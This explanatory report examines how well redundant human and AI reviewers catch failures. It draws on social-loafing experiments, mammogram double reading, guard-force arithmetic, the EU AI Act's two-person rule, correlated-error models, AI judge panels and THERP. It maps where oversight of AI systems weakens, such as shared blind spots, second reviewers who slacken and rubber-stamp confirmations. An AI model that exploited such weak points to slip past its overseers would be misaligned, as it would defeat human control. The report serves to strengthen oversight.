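Dietlind Cymek and other psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin ran most of these experiments. Their volunteers monitored simulated automation or searched images for defects. In one experiment, the volunteers believed a robot had searched first. No volunteers oversaw a real AI system, so the results apply only indirectly to AI oversight.

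### Why two people may each do less

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. In early experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly when others joined in. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains that people in a group may feel that others won't notice their contribution or don't need it. A second reviewer may have good reason to feel both, because it may be unclear who should have caught a failure that gets through, and a good first reviewer seldom leaves anything to find.

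A partner can also make people work harder. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier research in which people sometimes tried harder to make up for a weak colleague, or to outdo a colleague when others could see each person's contribution. The effect of a second reviewer therefore depends on how an organisation sets up the work.

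### Sharing the watch at a chemical plant

The Berlin group built a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Each volunteer did sums to order supplies, exchanged coolant, and monitored an automated system that reported the state of the plant's reaction chambers. To verify a report, the volunteer had to click on two readings and compare them with it, which left less time for the other tasks.

In experiments from 2007 and 2013, people who believed they shared the monitoring with a partner verified fewer reports than people who worked alone, and they were more likely to overlook a failure. But the people working alone checked almost everything, which left little room for a pair to do better.

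Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, compared pairs with individuals. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, monitored 144 reports in 48 minutes. Some thought they were solely responsible, and the rest shared the monitoring with a partner at the next desk. The researchers told the partners that only their joint result would count.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125 reports, counting each report that at least one of them checked. Two people who each checked as many reports as the solo participants, and chose them independently, would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore eliminated roughly half of the extra coverage a second person could have provided.

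The researchers concluded that loafing can cancel the whole benefit, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. With so few participants, though, the experiment can't rule out a real gain of that size. More worryingly, pairs had a clear lead in the first eight minutes that then almost disappeared, as solo participants checked more and partners checked slightly less. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how much participants checked but not whether they would catch a failure.

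In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who worked with a partner and expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even when their results were combined, the pairs did no better than one person working alone.

Other pairs in the same research expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as much as people working alone, found about as many failures each, and did better as a team. The feedback was due only after the task had ended, so expecting it was enough to make the difference.

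A 25% loss wouldn't normally cancel the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone catches 60% of failures, each loafing partner catches 45%, and together they catch about 70% if their errors are independent. The pair drops to the level of one person only if that person would catch about 89% of failures alone. The 2018 result therefore suggests that solo participants were already very good, that partners missed many of the same failures, or that the pairs' advantage was too small for the experiments to detect.

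Two earlier studies in aviation also found that two-person crews detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. The studies didn't measure how much each person checked, so they can't show whether loafing was the cause.

### One reviewer after another

In many workplaces, the second reviewer starts after the first has finished. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in 2022 with volunteers who checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. In one experiment, the second reviewer worked without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts, and neither person loafed.

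In the other experiment, the second reviewer saw the first reviewer's verdicts, which were nearly always right. These second reviewers checked less and less, and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone. First reviewers, who knew a colleague would see their work, kept up their effort. According to Cymek's later account, pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments, so the second reviewer's reduced effort cancelled only part of the benefit.

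Second reviewers seem to catch more errors when they have seen the first reviewer make mistakes. In a 1997 study of document checking, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had checked the documents first, but not when the colleague was less reliable. In an experiment on finding flaws in copper parts, second inspectors who were told beforehand that their partner was very experienced did no worse than those who were told nothing. This may be because the partner had found only 66% of the flaws and everyone could see what the partner had missed.

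If this pattern holds for AI, a second check will weaken as the first one gets better. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) came closest to testing this. The researchers asked students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards, and analysed results from 42. Some students worked alone. Others saw marks that appeared to come from a robot arm that had already checked the boards, but the researchers had scripted them. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images and missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

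People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched by moving a small window of sharp focus over a blurred picture of each board. They searched for about the same time, uncovered about as much of each board and gave similar ratings of their own effort. The researchers suspect that people with the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in. An organisation that measured only how long its second reviewers spent on each case would not have noticed the problem.

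Social loafing is only one possible explanation. For 240 images, people working with the robot had seen no unmarked defects, while people working alone had been finding defects throughout. The low-prevalence effect or automation bias could therefore also explain why those with the robot missed more. The experiment can't separate these causes because the groups differed in all these respects.

Together, the robot and the person still found about 98% of the 96 defects, compared with about 80% for people working alone. But on average both missed 1.7 defects. If the second reviewers had been as alert as the solo participants, both would have missed only 0.8.

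### When the second reviewer has nothing else to do

The chemical-plant volunteers had to do several tasks at once, which may have tempted them to leave the checking to a partner. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, the participants' only task was to search imitation mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. One image in ten contained an E, and the frame around the images changed colour if participants took too long.

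In the first experiment, Cymek analysed the results of 60 blinded reviewers. They were never really connected to a partner. Cymek combined their separate results afterwards to see what a pair would have found. Reviewers working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Pairs also raised about twice as many false alarms, but the total was only 3 in 320 images.

Pairs did slightly better than two independent copies of the average solo participant, who would have found about 64% of the targets. Participants in pairs happened to find more targets individually, at 50% for first inspectors and 46% for second inspectors, which can explain the pairs' advantage without partners being especially good at covering each other's gaps. Their individual advantage over the solo group could be due to chance. Second inspectors found about 42% of the targets that the first had missed, only a little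 below their rate for all targets, so the two people's misses were close to independent. The partners were strangers who had each had the same brief training and shared no marks or advice. Colleagues who rely on the same AI system may have many more misses in common, in which case a second person would give less protection.

In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks from a partner who marked every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none after that, as if suddenly tired or distracted. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 34% of the targets, compared with 36% for people working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had spent less time per image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone. They also raised fewer false alarms than either group, which suggests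 that they wanted stronger evidence before adding a mark.

Seeing a colleague's marks did much less harm here than at the chemical plant, which is encouraging for second checks. One reason may be that the second inspectors had no competing tasks. If so, the second check is likely to weaken during a surge, when reviewers have the most to do. Similarly, hospital staff who double-check medicines said in interviews that people neglected the second check under time pressure and deferred to a senior colleague.

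### Two radiologists and one mammogram

Double reading of mammograms, in which two radiologists examine the same images, is the usual example of a second reviewer who helps. In a screening programme, perhaps 3 to 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. Double reading is popular, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In Cymek's review, some studies found that it detected slightly more cancers, others found no gain, and one reported that false alarms outweighed the gain.

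A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared blinded and unblinded second readings of mammograms. Blinded readers detected marginally more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms. This fits the Berlin finding that blinding keeps second reviewers from reducing their effort, but none of the mammogram studies measured how hard the radiologists looked. Blinded readers might also have detected more cancers because they couldn't anchor on the first reader's answer.

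Accountability may help radiologists too. Each reading usually has the radiologist's name on it, and a missed cancer is often discovered later. The Berlin volunteers who loafed, by contrast, knew that nobody would assess them individually.

The value of a second reader also depends on how disagreements are resolved. In the blinded letter search, Cymek counted a target as found if either person marked it. If both had needed to mark it, the pairs would have found about 24% of the targets, fewer than one person working alone, and would have raised fewer false alarms.

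A common compromise is to let a third person settle disagreements, but the result then depends heavily on that person's judgment. In the letter search, exactly one of the two inspectors marked about 47% of the targets. If a third person had upheld half of those marks, the team would have found about 48% of the targets, little more than one person working alone. If the third person had upheld nine in ten, the team would have found about 66%. These calculations are illustrative and use data from volunteers looking for letters. A skilled radiologist who knows where to look may well settle most disagreements correctly.

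### Can a larger team be worse than a smaller one?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States hurried to add guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a facility less secure, partly because each might leave the work to the others. Bunn examined the calculation behind this claim in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004).

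Suppose that one guard working alone is 75% effective, and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. For a team of n guards, where e is the effectiveness of each one:

e = 0.75 − 0.15 × (n − 1)

team effectiveness = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A second guard raises the team's effectiveness from 75% to 84%. With five guards it is only 56%, and with six it is zero, because each guard has become useless. Bunn showed how much this depends on subtracting a fixed amount. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, the same formula gives a very different picture:

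| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 each time | Multiply by 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. He also points out that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is. Some influences may work in the opposite direction, since guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered might run away, while a larger force might stand and fight.

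The Berlin experiments supply some of the missing data, although their participants monitored automation rather than fences. Working with a partner reduced the number of checks each person made by about 25% in the 2016 experiment, and the number of failures each person found by 25% in the 2018 research. Sagan's first step, from 75% to 60%, is a 20% loss, so his assumption is not too pessimistic for pairs who share responsibility and expect no individual feedback, though it is for blinded reviewers who work in sequence, who showed no loss. None of these experiments tested more than two people on the same task, and the columns of the table differ most from the third person onwards. The collapse at six therefore follows from the formula and has not been observed.

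Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's argument with a computer simulation of a guard force. Shirking made extra guards less useful, but the risk of a common-cause failure, in this case an infiltrator among the guards, made security decline as the force grew. Shirking then made the damage worse. The simulation has the same weakness as Sagan's calculation because its results follow from assumed relationships, not records of real guards.

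An organisation can also assign extra reviewers to separate cases, so that no one has a partner's check to rely on. In the earlier queueing example, requiring two full reviews of every request would cut the ten reviewers' capacity from 300 requests an hour to 150, and the queue would grow even at the ordinary rate of 200 an hour, before any surge. Second checks are therefore easier to justify for the few decisions where a miss would do the most harm.

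### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires a second check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a database of wanted people. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

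The requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove the second check in cases where a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest or a refused asylum claim.

Where the rule does apply, both people must confirm a match, so either can block it. This catches more false matches than letting one reviewer overrule the other, but it also blocks more correct ones. The rule doesn't help when the system fails to identify someone it should have, because nobody reviews a match that the system never proposed.

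The word "separately" suggests that each person must do their own check. But the article doesn't require the second person to work without seeing the first one's verdict, or the two to have different training or managers. Recital 73, which explains the rule, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the recital, an automatic record of the two verifications could be sufficient. If an officer clicked "confirm" a second after seeing that a colleague had confirmed a match, the record would look much the same as if both had studied the faces.

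Article 12 of the Act requires these systems to log who verified each result. This makes individual reviewers identifiable, which should discourage loafing. But in the Berlin research, the advantage returned when people expected feedback on their own performance, and the Act doesn't require such feedback. An organisation could go beyond the rule by hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer and telling both that it will assess their decisions individually. Both would still start from the same match, so a convincing false match could mislead them both.

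## How much protection is lost when reviewers make the same mistakes?

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of an AI system's failures would both miss 1% if they erred independently, but 3.7% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) were 0.3. The relative loss of protection grows with the number of reviewers. Five such reviewers would all miss 1 failure in 100,000 if they erred independently, but about 800 in 100,000 under one common statistical model with the same correlation.

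The correlation of 0.3 is an illustrative assumption. Evidence on real correlations comes from student programmers, AI forecasters, and medical trainees who used the same AI system. The trainees' errors became less alike when they saw the AI's advice, but other people gave up correct answers when several AI advisers agreed on a wrong one.

### From correlation to missed failures

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share p of the failures. Error correlation compares how often both miss with how often they would both miss by chance:

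ρ = [P(both miss) − p²] ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

If their misses are independent, both miss p² of the failures and ρ is 0. If they miss exactly the same failures, both miss p of them and ρ is 1. Rearranging the formula gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the probability that both reviewers miss a failure is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037. The second reviewer catches 90% of all failures but only 63% of those the first reviewer missed.

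In practice, the correlation between reviewers' misses (ρ) can be much lower. In Cymek's blinded letter search, both strangers in a pair missed the same target 29% of the time, compared with about 27% if their misses had been independent, so ρ was only about 0.08.

For three or more reviewers, p and ρ don't settle the answer, because the same correlation between pairs can come from different patterns of misses. The beta-binomial model assumes that some failures are harder to spot than others. Each failure has its own probability of escaping a reviewer, these probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1), and reviewers then succeed or fail independently on each failure. The chance that all n reviewers miss is

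P(all miss) = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, a is 0.233 and b is 2.1.

A shared blind spot produces a different pattern of misses. Suppose 3.2% of failures never appear on any reviewer's screen, and each reviewer independently misses 7% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, and ρ is still 0.3.

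| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, beta-binomial model | All miss, shared blind spot | Effective number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 2.3 |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 2.7 |

Under the beta-binomial model, each extra reviewer helps, but less than the one before. If reviewers share a blind spot, nearly all the benefit of adding reviewers comes from the second one. A team of five with a blind spot would miss four times as many failures as one that follows the beta-binomial model, but an organisation that tested its reviewers only in pairs could not tell which situation it was in.

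The last column comes from a formula that statisticians use for averages:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Suppose five people each score the risk of an action and the organisation acts on the average score. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.3, that average is about as noisy as the average of 2.3 independent scores. Adding more people never raises this effective number above 3.3, which is 1 divided by the correlation. These figures assume that everyone's scores are equally noisy and that every pair has the same correlation.

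The effective number does not give the chance that everyone misses. Raising 0.1 to the power of 2.3 gives 0.5%, which is too low for either model in the table. The effective number also doesn't account for a bias that everyone shares. If all five people rate every risk two points too low, their average is also two points too low, and the correlation between their scores doesn't show this error.

### Hard cases

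Reviewers who never meet can miss the same failures because some failures are hard for nearly everyone to spot. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzes the consequences of this for N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. The same mathematics applies to reviewers.

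Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular failure. It is low for an obvious failure and high for a subtle one. If reviewers work separately, the chance that two of them miss that failure is θ². Averaged over all failures,

P(one reviewer misses) = average of θ = p

P(both miss) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every failure is equally hard to spot. Otherwise, the pair misses more than p² of failures, even though neither reviewer influences the other. Suppose one failure in ten is hard to spot, and each reviewer misses 55% of the hard failures and 5% of the easy ones. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all failures, and 3.25% are missed by both, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.25.

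The effect could be large for people who oversee coding agents. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 25% of attempts left the refund defect unfixed and 92% left the overlapping gym classes unfixed. In an equal mix of these defects, two programmers working separately would both fail 45% of the time, compared with 34% if their failures were independent. The difference in difficulty between the defects is enough to produce a correlation (ρ) of 0.46 between the programmers' failures. Few pairs of defects differ this much, so a more typical mix would give a lower value.

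Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening object. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

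Six of the 27 versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests, but on some tests eight versions failed together. Even if every version had failed on 1% of the tests, the chance that eight would ever fail on the same test would have been less than 1 in 5,000 if failures were independent. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion that their results rule out a model of independent errors "at the 99% confidence level".

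The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. The experiment measured failures in programs that students wrote for a single problem, so it doesn't give a value of ρ for human reviewers. But it does show that competent people working separately won't necessarily make independent mistakes.

Separate versions of a program can still be worth having. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) finds clear evidence that they improve reliability, but no agreement on how much.

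### Different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the difficulty model to teams that deliberately use different methods. A failure that is hard to spot with method A may be easy with method B. The chance that both reviewers miss becomes

P(both miss) = pA × pB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same failures are hard to catch with both methods. It is negative if the failures that are hard to catch with one method are easy to catch with the other, and the pair then does better than two independent reviewers would. This can't happen in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where the corresponding term is a variance, which is never negative.

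Suppose one overseer reads an agent's code while another runs the program and examines the results. Half of the failures are easy to see in the code. The reader misses 2% of those and 18% of the rest, while the tester misses 18% of those and 2% of the rest. Each misses 10% of all failures, but only 0.36% get past both. If a second reader replaced the tester, 1.64% would get past both.

Such a difference helped the X-ray scientist described by Luthra and colleagues, because a plot of the results revealed a fault that rechecking the settings would have missed.

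Reviewers' methods have to differ in ways that affect which failures they miss. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in programmers' working environments would do little to reduce correlated failures. By analogy, a second reviewer who follows the same checklist in another office probably adds little diversity, while one who tests the program instead of reading it may add a lot.

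Littlewood and Miller's result shows what is possible but doesn't predict what a given pair of methods will achieve. There is also no simple rule for the best mix when two out of three versions must be right. Littlewood and Miller found that any such rule seems to depend on conditions nobody can check in practice.

### Training, information and emergencies

Shared training can make a failure hard for a whole team to catch. If a course never mentions refunds, its graduates may all fail to test them. Reviewers who trained elsewhere might catch what the team misses, so the remedy is the same as for hard cases.

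Different methods help less when everyone relies on the same faulty information. At the Milford Haven refinery, a third operator in the control room would have seen the same misleading valve display. A separate sensor, or someone sent to look at the valve, would have helped more.

An emergency makes overseers fail together for a period rather than on a particular kind of case. The overseers in the earlier example each miss 10% of failures on ordinary days but 60% on one day in twenty. For them, ρ is zero within any one day but about 0.11 over the long run. With three such overseers, 1.2% of failures would get past all of them, six times as many as with three independent reviewers who have the same average miss rate.

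Reserve staff would help only if the emergency left them unaffected. If they faced the same alarms and deadline as the reviewers on duty, their performance would suffer too.

### Does shared AI advice make people fail together?

An AI adviser could make reviewers' mistakes more or less correlated. If it misleads all of them on the same cases, they will make the same mistakes. But if it helps with cases that most of them would otherwise get wrong, it removes some of the mistakes they would have shared.

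*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct evidence, from two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a large Chinese teaching hospital. In the main experiment, 336 trainees with no experience of diagnosing scans attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. They then judged whether each of 30 chest scans showed lung cancer, and half of the scans did. An AI system outlined the suspicious spot on each scan, gave a probability of cancer and listed several measurements. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans, and the researchers warned the trainees that it could be wrong.

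The researchers randomly assigned each trainee to see the AI's output only in the workshop, only while judging the 30 scans, in both phases, or in neither. They then calculated the majority vote of every possible group of three trainees within each condition. The members of these groups never discussed the scans with each other.

| When trainees had AI assistance | Accuracy of one trainee | Accuracy of a majority of three | Majority accuracy if errors were independent | Cancers the majority missed |
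|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 17.5% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 23.0% |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 21.6% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 9.1% |

The majority was right 82.6% of the time among trainees who had the AI only while judging, compared with 70.5% among those who never had it. Some of this gain came from better individual judgments, and some came from less overlap in their errors. Shared errors lowered the majority's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points without the AI and by 2.3 points with it.

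For each mistake a trainee made, the researchers also counted how many of the 83 other trainees in the same condition made it too. The average fell from 47 without the AI to 26 with it. Part of this drop occurred because trainees made fewer mistakes with the AI. If mistakes had been spread randomly across scans, the averages would have been about 27 and 20, so the AI reduced the overlap beyond chance from about 20 trainees to about 6.

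These counts imply a ρ of about 0.36 without the AI and 0.09 with it. With those values, the beta-binomial model predicts majority accuracies of about 70% and 83%, very close to the actual results. This gives some support for using the model when reviewers differ mainly because some cases are harder than others.

Under the difficulty model, the AI could explain the drop if it helped most with scans that many trainees would have misjudged, making the scans more equal in difficulty. The researchers suggest instead that trainees who compared their own judgment with the AI's, scan by scan, each developed their own way of reading the images. The experiment didn't measure how people reasoned, so both explanations remain possible.

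Trainees also didn't simply copy the AI. Those who had it only while judging misjudged 33% of the scans it got wrong and 23% of those it got right, so its errors did little to make them err on the same scans. If all of them had copied it, any group of three would have scored 83.3%, slightly more than the actual 82.6%, but everyone would have made the same five mistakes. A manager who looked only at accuracy could not have told which had happened.

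AI assistance in the workshop made individuals more accurate, but shared errors then lowered the majority's accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 5.1 points without AI. Everyone had learned from the same ten cases with the same AI annotations, which may have taught them all to look for certain features and overlook others.

A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, tested whether the benefit lasts after the AI is removed. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans and worked alone on the last 15. On those last scans, a majority of three trainees was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for trainees who had never had the AI. Shared errors lowered the majority's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points in the first group and 5.2 in the second. Temporary use of an AI system therefore need not leave people making the same mistakes when they later work alone.

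### Fewer shared errors, more missed cancers

For a safety check, the share of cancers missed, shown in the last column of the table, matters more than overall accuracy. When trainees had the AI only while judging, the majority missed 21.6% of the cancers, up from 17.5% without it, and individual trainees missed 29%, up from 21%. Accuracy rose because false alarms by the majority fell from 41.5% of the healthy scans to 13.2%.

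If misses had been independent, a majority of three trainees would have missed about 12% of the cancers without the AI and 21% with it. The actual figures were 17.5% and 21.6%. Trainees with the AI missed different cancers, but each missed so many that the group still did worse than without it. Only the trainees who had the AI in both phases missed fewer cancers than those who never had it. Reviewers whose misses are weakly correlated can therefore still give poor protection if each of them misses often.

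The main experiment also can't show how often several people would miss the same AI failure. The correlation covers all 30 scans, but the AI was wrong on only five, and the paper doesn't report shared errors separately for those five. Only those scans contained an AI failure to miss, and shared advice should do the most to make people fail together when it is wrong. The participants were also novices who were paid for good results and had no emergency to deal with.

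### Keeping human and AI judgments apart

An organisation could avoid shared advice by asking people to judge cases without seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a version of this approach in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

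The researchers simulated the procedure using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice on all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. The largest gains came from cases where the first person was wrong and the AI was right. In those cases, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people given correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time.

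When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure did worse. If the first person had the right answer, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, separate judgments were about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who received advice and 17 points less accurate than one person working without AI.

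The difficulty model helps explain this. Cases that mislead an AI system tend to be hard for people too, so the tiebreaker sees an unusually difficult set. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The procedure is therefore useful for getting more correct answers, if people are clearly better than chance at the task, but it is poor at catching the AI's mistakes.

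Disagreement is more useful to an overseer as a reason to block the AI's action than as a reason to call in a tiebreaker. A mistake would then get through only when the first person made the same mistake. But there would be many more interruptions, since people and AI disagreed in about a third of the cases, and these could cause a long queue during a surge.

### Panels of AI judges

Organisations can also add AI reviewers, which cost less than people and don't tire. If several models review each output and their errors are independent, the majority verdict becomes more reliable as more models are added. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they may make the same mistakes.

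In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. If an organisation averaged the three forecasts, the effective number of independent forecasters would be 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.2, three people would be worth about 2.1 independent forecasters.

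The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how far the models shared avoidable mistakes. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1, even if the events were as unpredictable as coin tosses. Part of the correlation therefore reflects outcomes that nobody could have foreseen. Forecasting errors are also different from misses, so the figure should not be used directly in the formula for two reviewers.

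Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' biases. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no further than their general movement towards the truth could explain. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The crowd was also much more accurate than the models, so it had little reason to follow them.

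Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right when judges' errors are correlated, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) explain in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 1.4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the beta-binomial model puts this at 12%, although the user sees five matching verdicts in both cases. Neither these calculations nor Spiro's forecasts measure how often AI judges miss the same faulty output.

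People find it hard to disagree with a unanimous panel. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five simple AI models, each 70% accurate, and could then change their answer. In two of the three tasks, participants did better with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement.

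When participants were right and the majority of a three-model panel was wrong, they kept their answer much less often if the panel was unanimous:

| Task | Kept a correct answer against a split panel | Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% |

Two overseers who saw the same unanimous, mistaken panel would probably both accept its mistakes more often, so correlated errors among the AI judges could lead to correlated errors among the people who check them. In the hospital experiment, by contrast, trainees saw one adviser's answer alongside the full scan and rejected two-thirds of its mistakes. The tasks differ in too many ways to prove that the number of advisers caused the difference. But in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people resisted the majority's mistakes much more when a single model dissented,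 which is a reason to show overseers any disagreement instead of only the majority verdict.

Too little disagreement among reviewers can be a warning. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent advisers, each 90% accurate, would split with at least two on each side 61% of the time. A much lower rate could mean that a panel's members are making the same mistakes or that the questions are easy, so the organisation would have to check the panel against failures it already knows about.

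That check needs many known failures. Among 100, two judges who each miss 10% would both miss about one if they were independent and about four if ρ were 0.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 1,000, the counts would be about 10 and 37, which are much easier to tell apart. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming independence.

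## How do high-hazard industries estimate the chance of human error?

The nuclear, rail, chemical and oil industries estimate the chance of human error in broadly the same way, using human reliability analysis. Analysts give a task a base error rate, then raise or lower it for conditions such as haste or a poor display. The main result is the human error probability, which is the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities for error.

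The error rates come from control rooms, laboratory experiments and expert judgment, and none comes from people overseeing AI. But the methods address a similar problem. In a rare emergency, a few people have to notice something, understand it and act, and there are too few past cases to estimate the error rate by counting failures.

### Why nuclear power built these methods

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency reliably by counting them. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the events that could start an accident and combine the probabilities of the failures that would have to follow. They can use maintenance records to estimate how often pumps fail to start. But operators also start pumps, so engineers have to include the chance of operator error, since leaving it out would mean assuming that operators never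 make mistakes.

In the 1960s, Alan Swain of Sandia National Laboratories and his colleagues collected error rates for people who assembled nuclear weapons. By 1975 he had adapted his method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), for a government study of reactor safety. Swain and Guttmann (1980) expanded that work in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, published the year after the Three Mile Island accident. The final version (Sandia National Laboratories, 1983) was also meant to help users recognise equipment, procedures and policies that make errors likely.

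### THERP: one job, many small errors

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) applies the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) to a small leak of reactor coolant.

First, the engineers who model the plant define the failures that matter, because they know which mistakes would disable a safety system. In the example, one such failure is that operators don't switch the emergency pumps to recirculated water when a storage tank runs low.

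An analyst then breaks the job into steps, visits the plant, and asks an operator to talk through each action until the analyst could do it, or at least follow it fully. For each action, the analyst lists the equipment, the signal that shows whether the action worked, and the likely errors. These may be errors of omission, such as skipping a step, or of commission, such as turning the wrong switch. Bell and Swain's list for the control room contains 27 possible errors.

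Many of these errors depend on the layout of the plant. For example, coloured tape marked off a group of four valve switches, so operators were unlikely to pick the wrong group. But a similar switch sat next to the last of the four, so someone might adjust three of the right valves and one wrong one. Bell and Swain allowed for a wrong choice at each of four switches in a poorly laid out ventilation room, but not at a valve that stood alone in a stairwell.

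Analysts then look up a base probability for each error in the handbook's tables. Picking the wrong control from a row of similar ones, for instance, has a probability of 0.003 if only labels distinguish them and 0.001 if they are in clearly marked groups. Each probability has an "error factor" that gives its range. If the listed probability is 0.003 and the error factor is 3, the actual probability should lie between 0.001 and 0.009 in about 90% of situations. These limits also rest on judgment, and Bell and Swain warn against reading them as statistical confidence limits.

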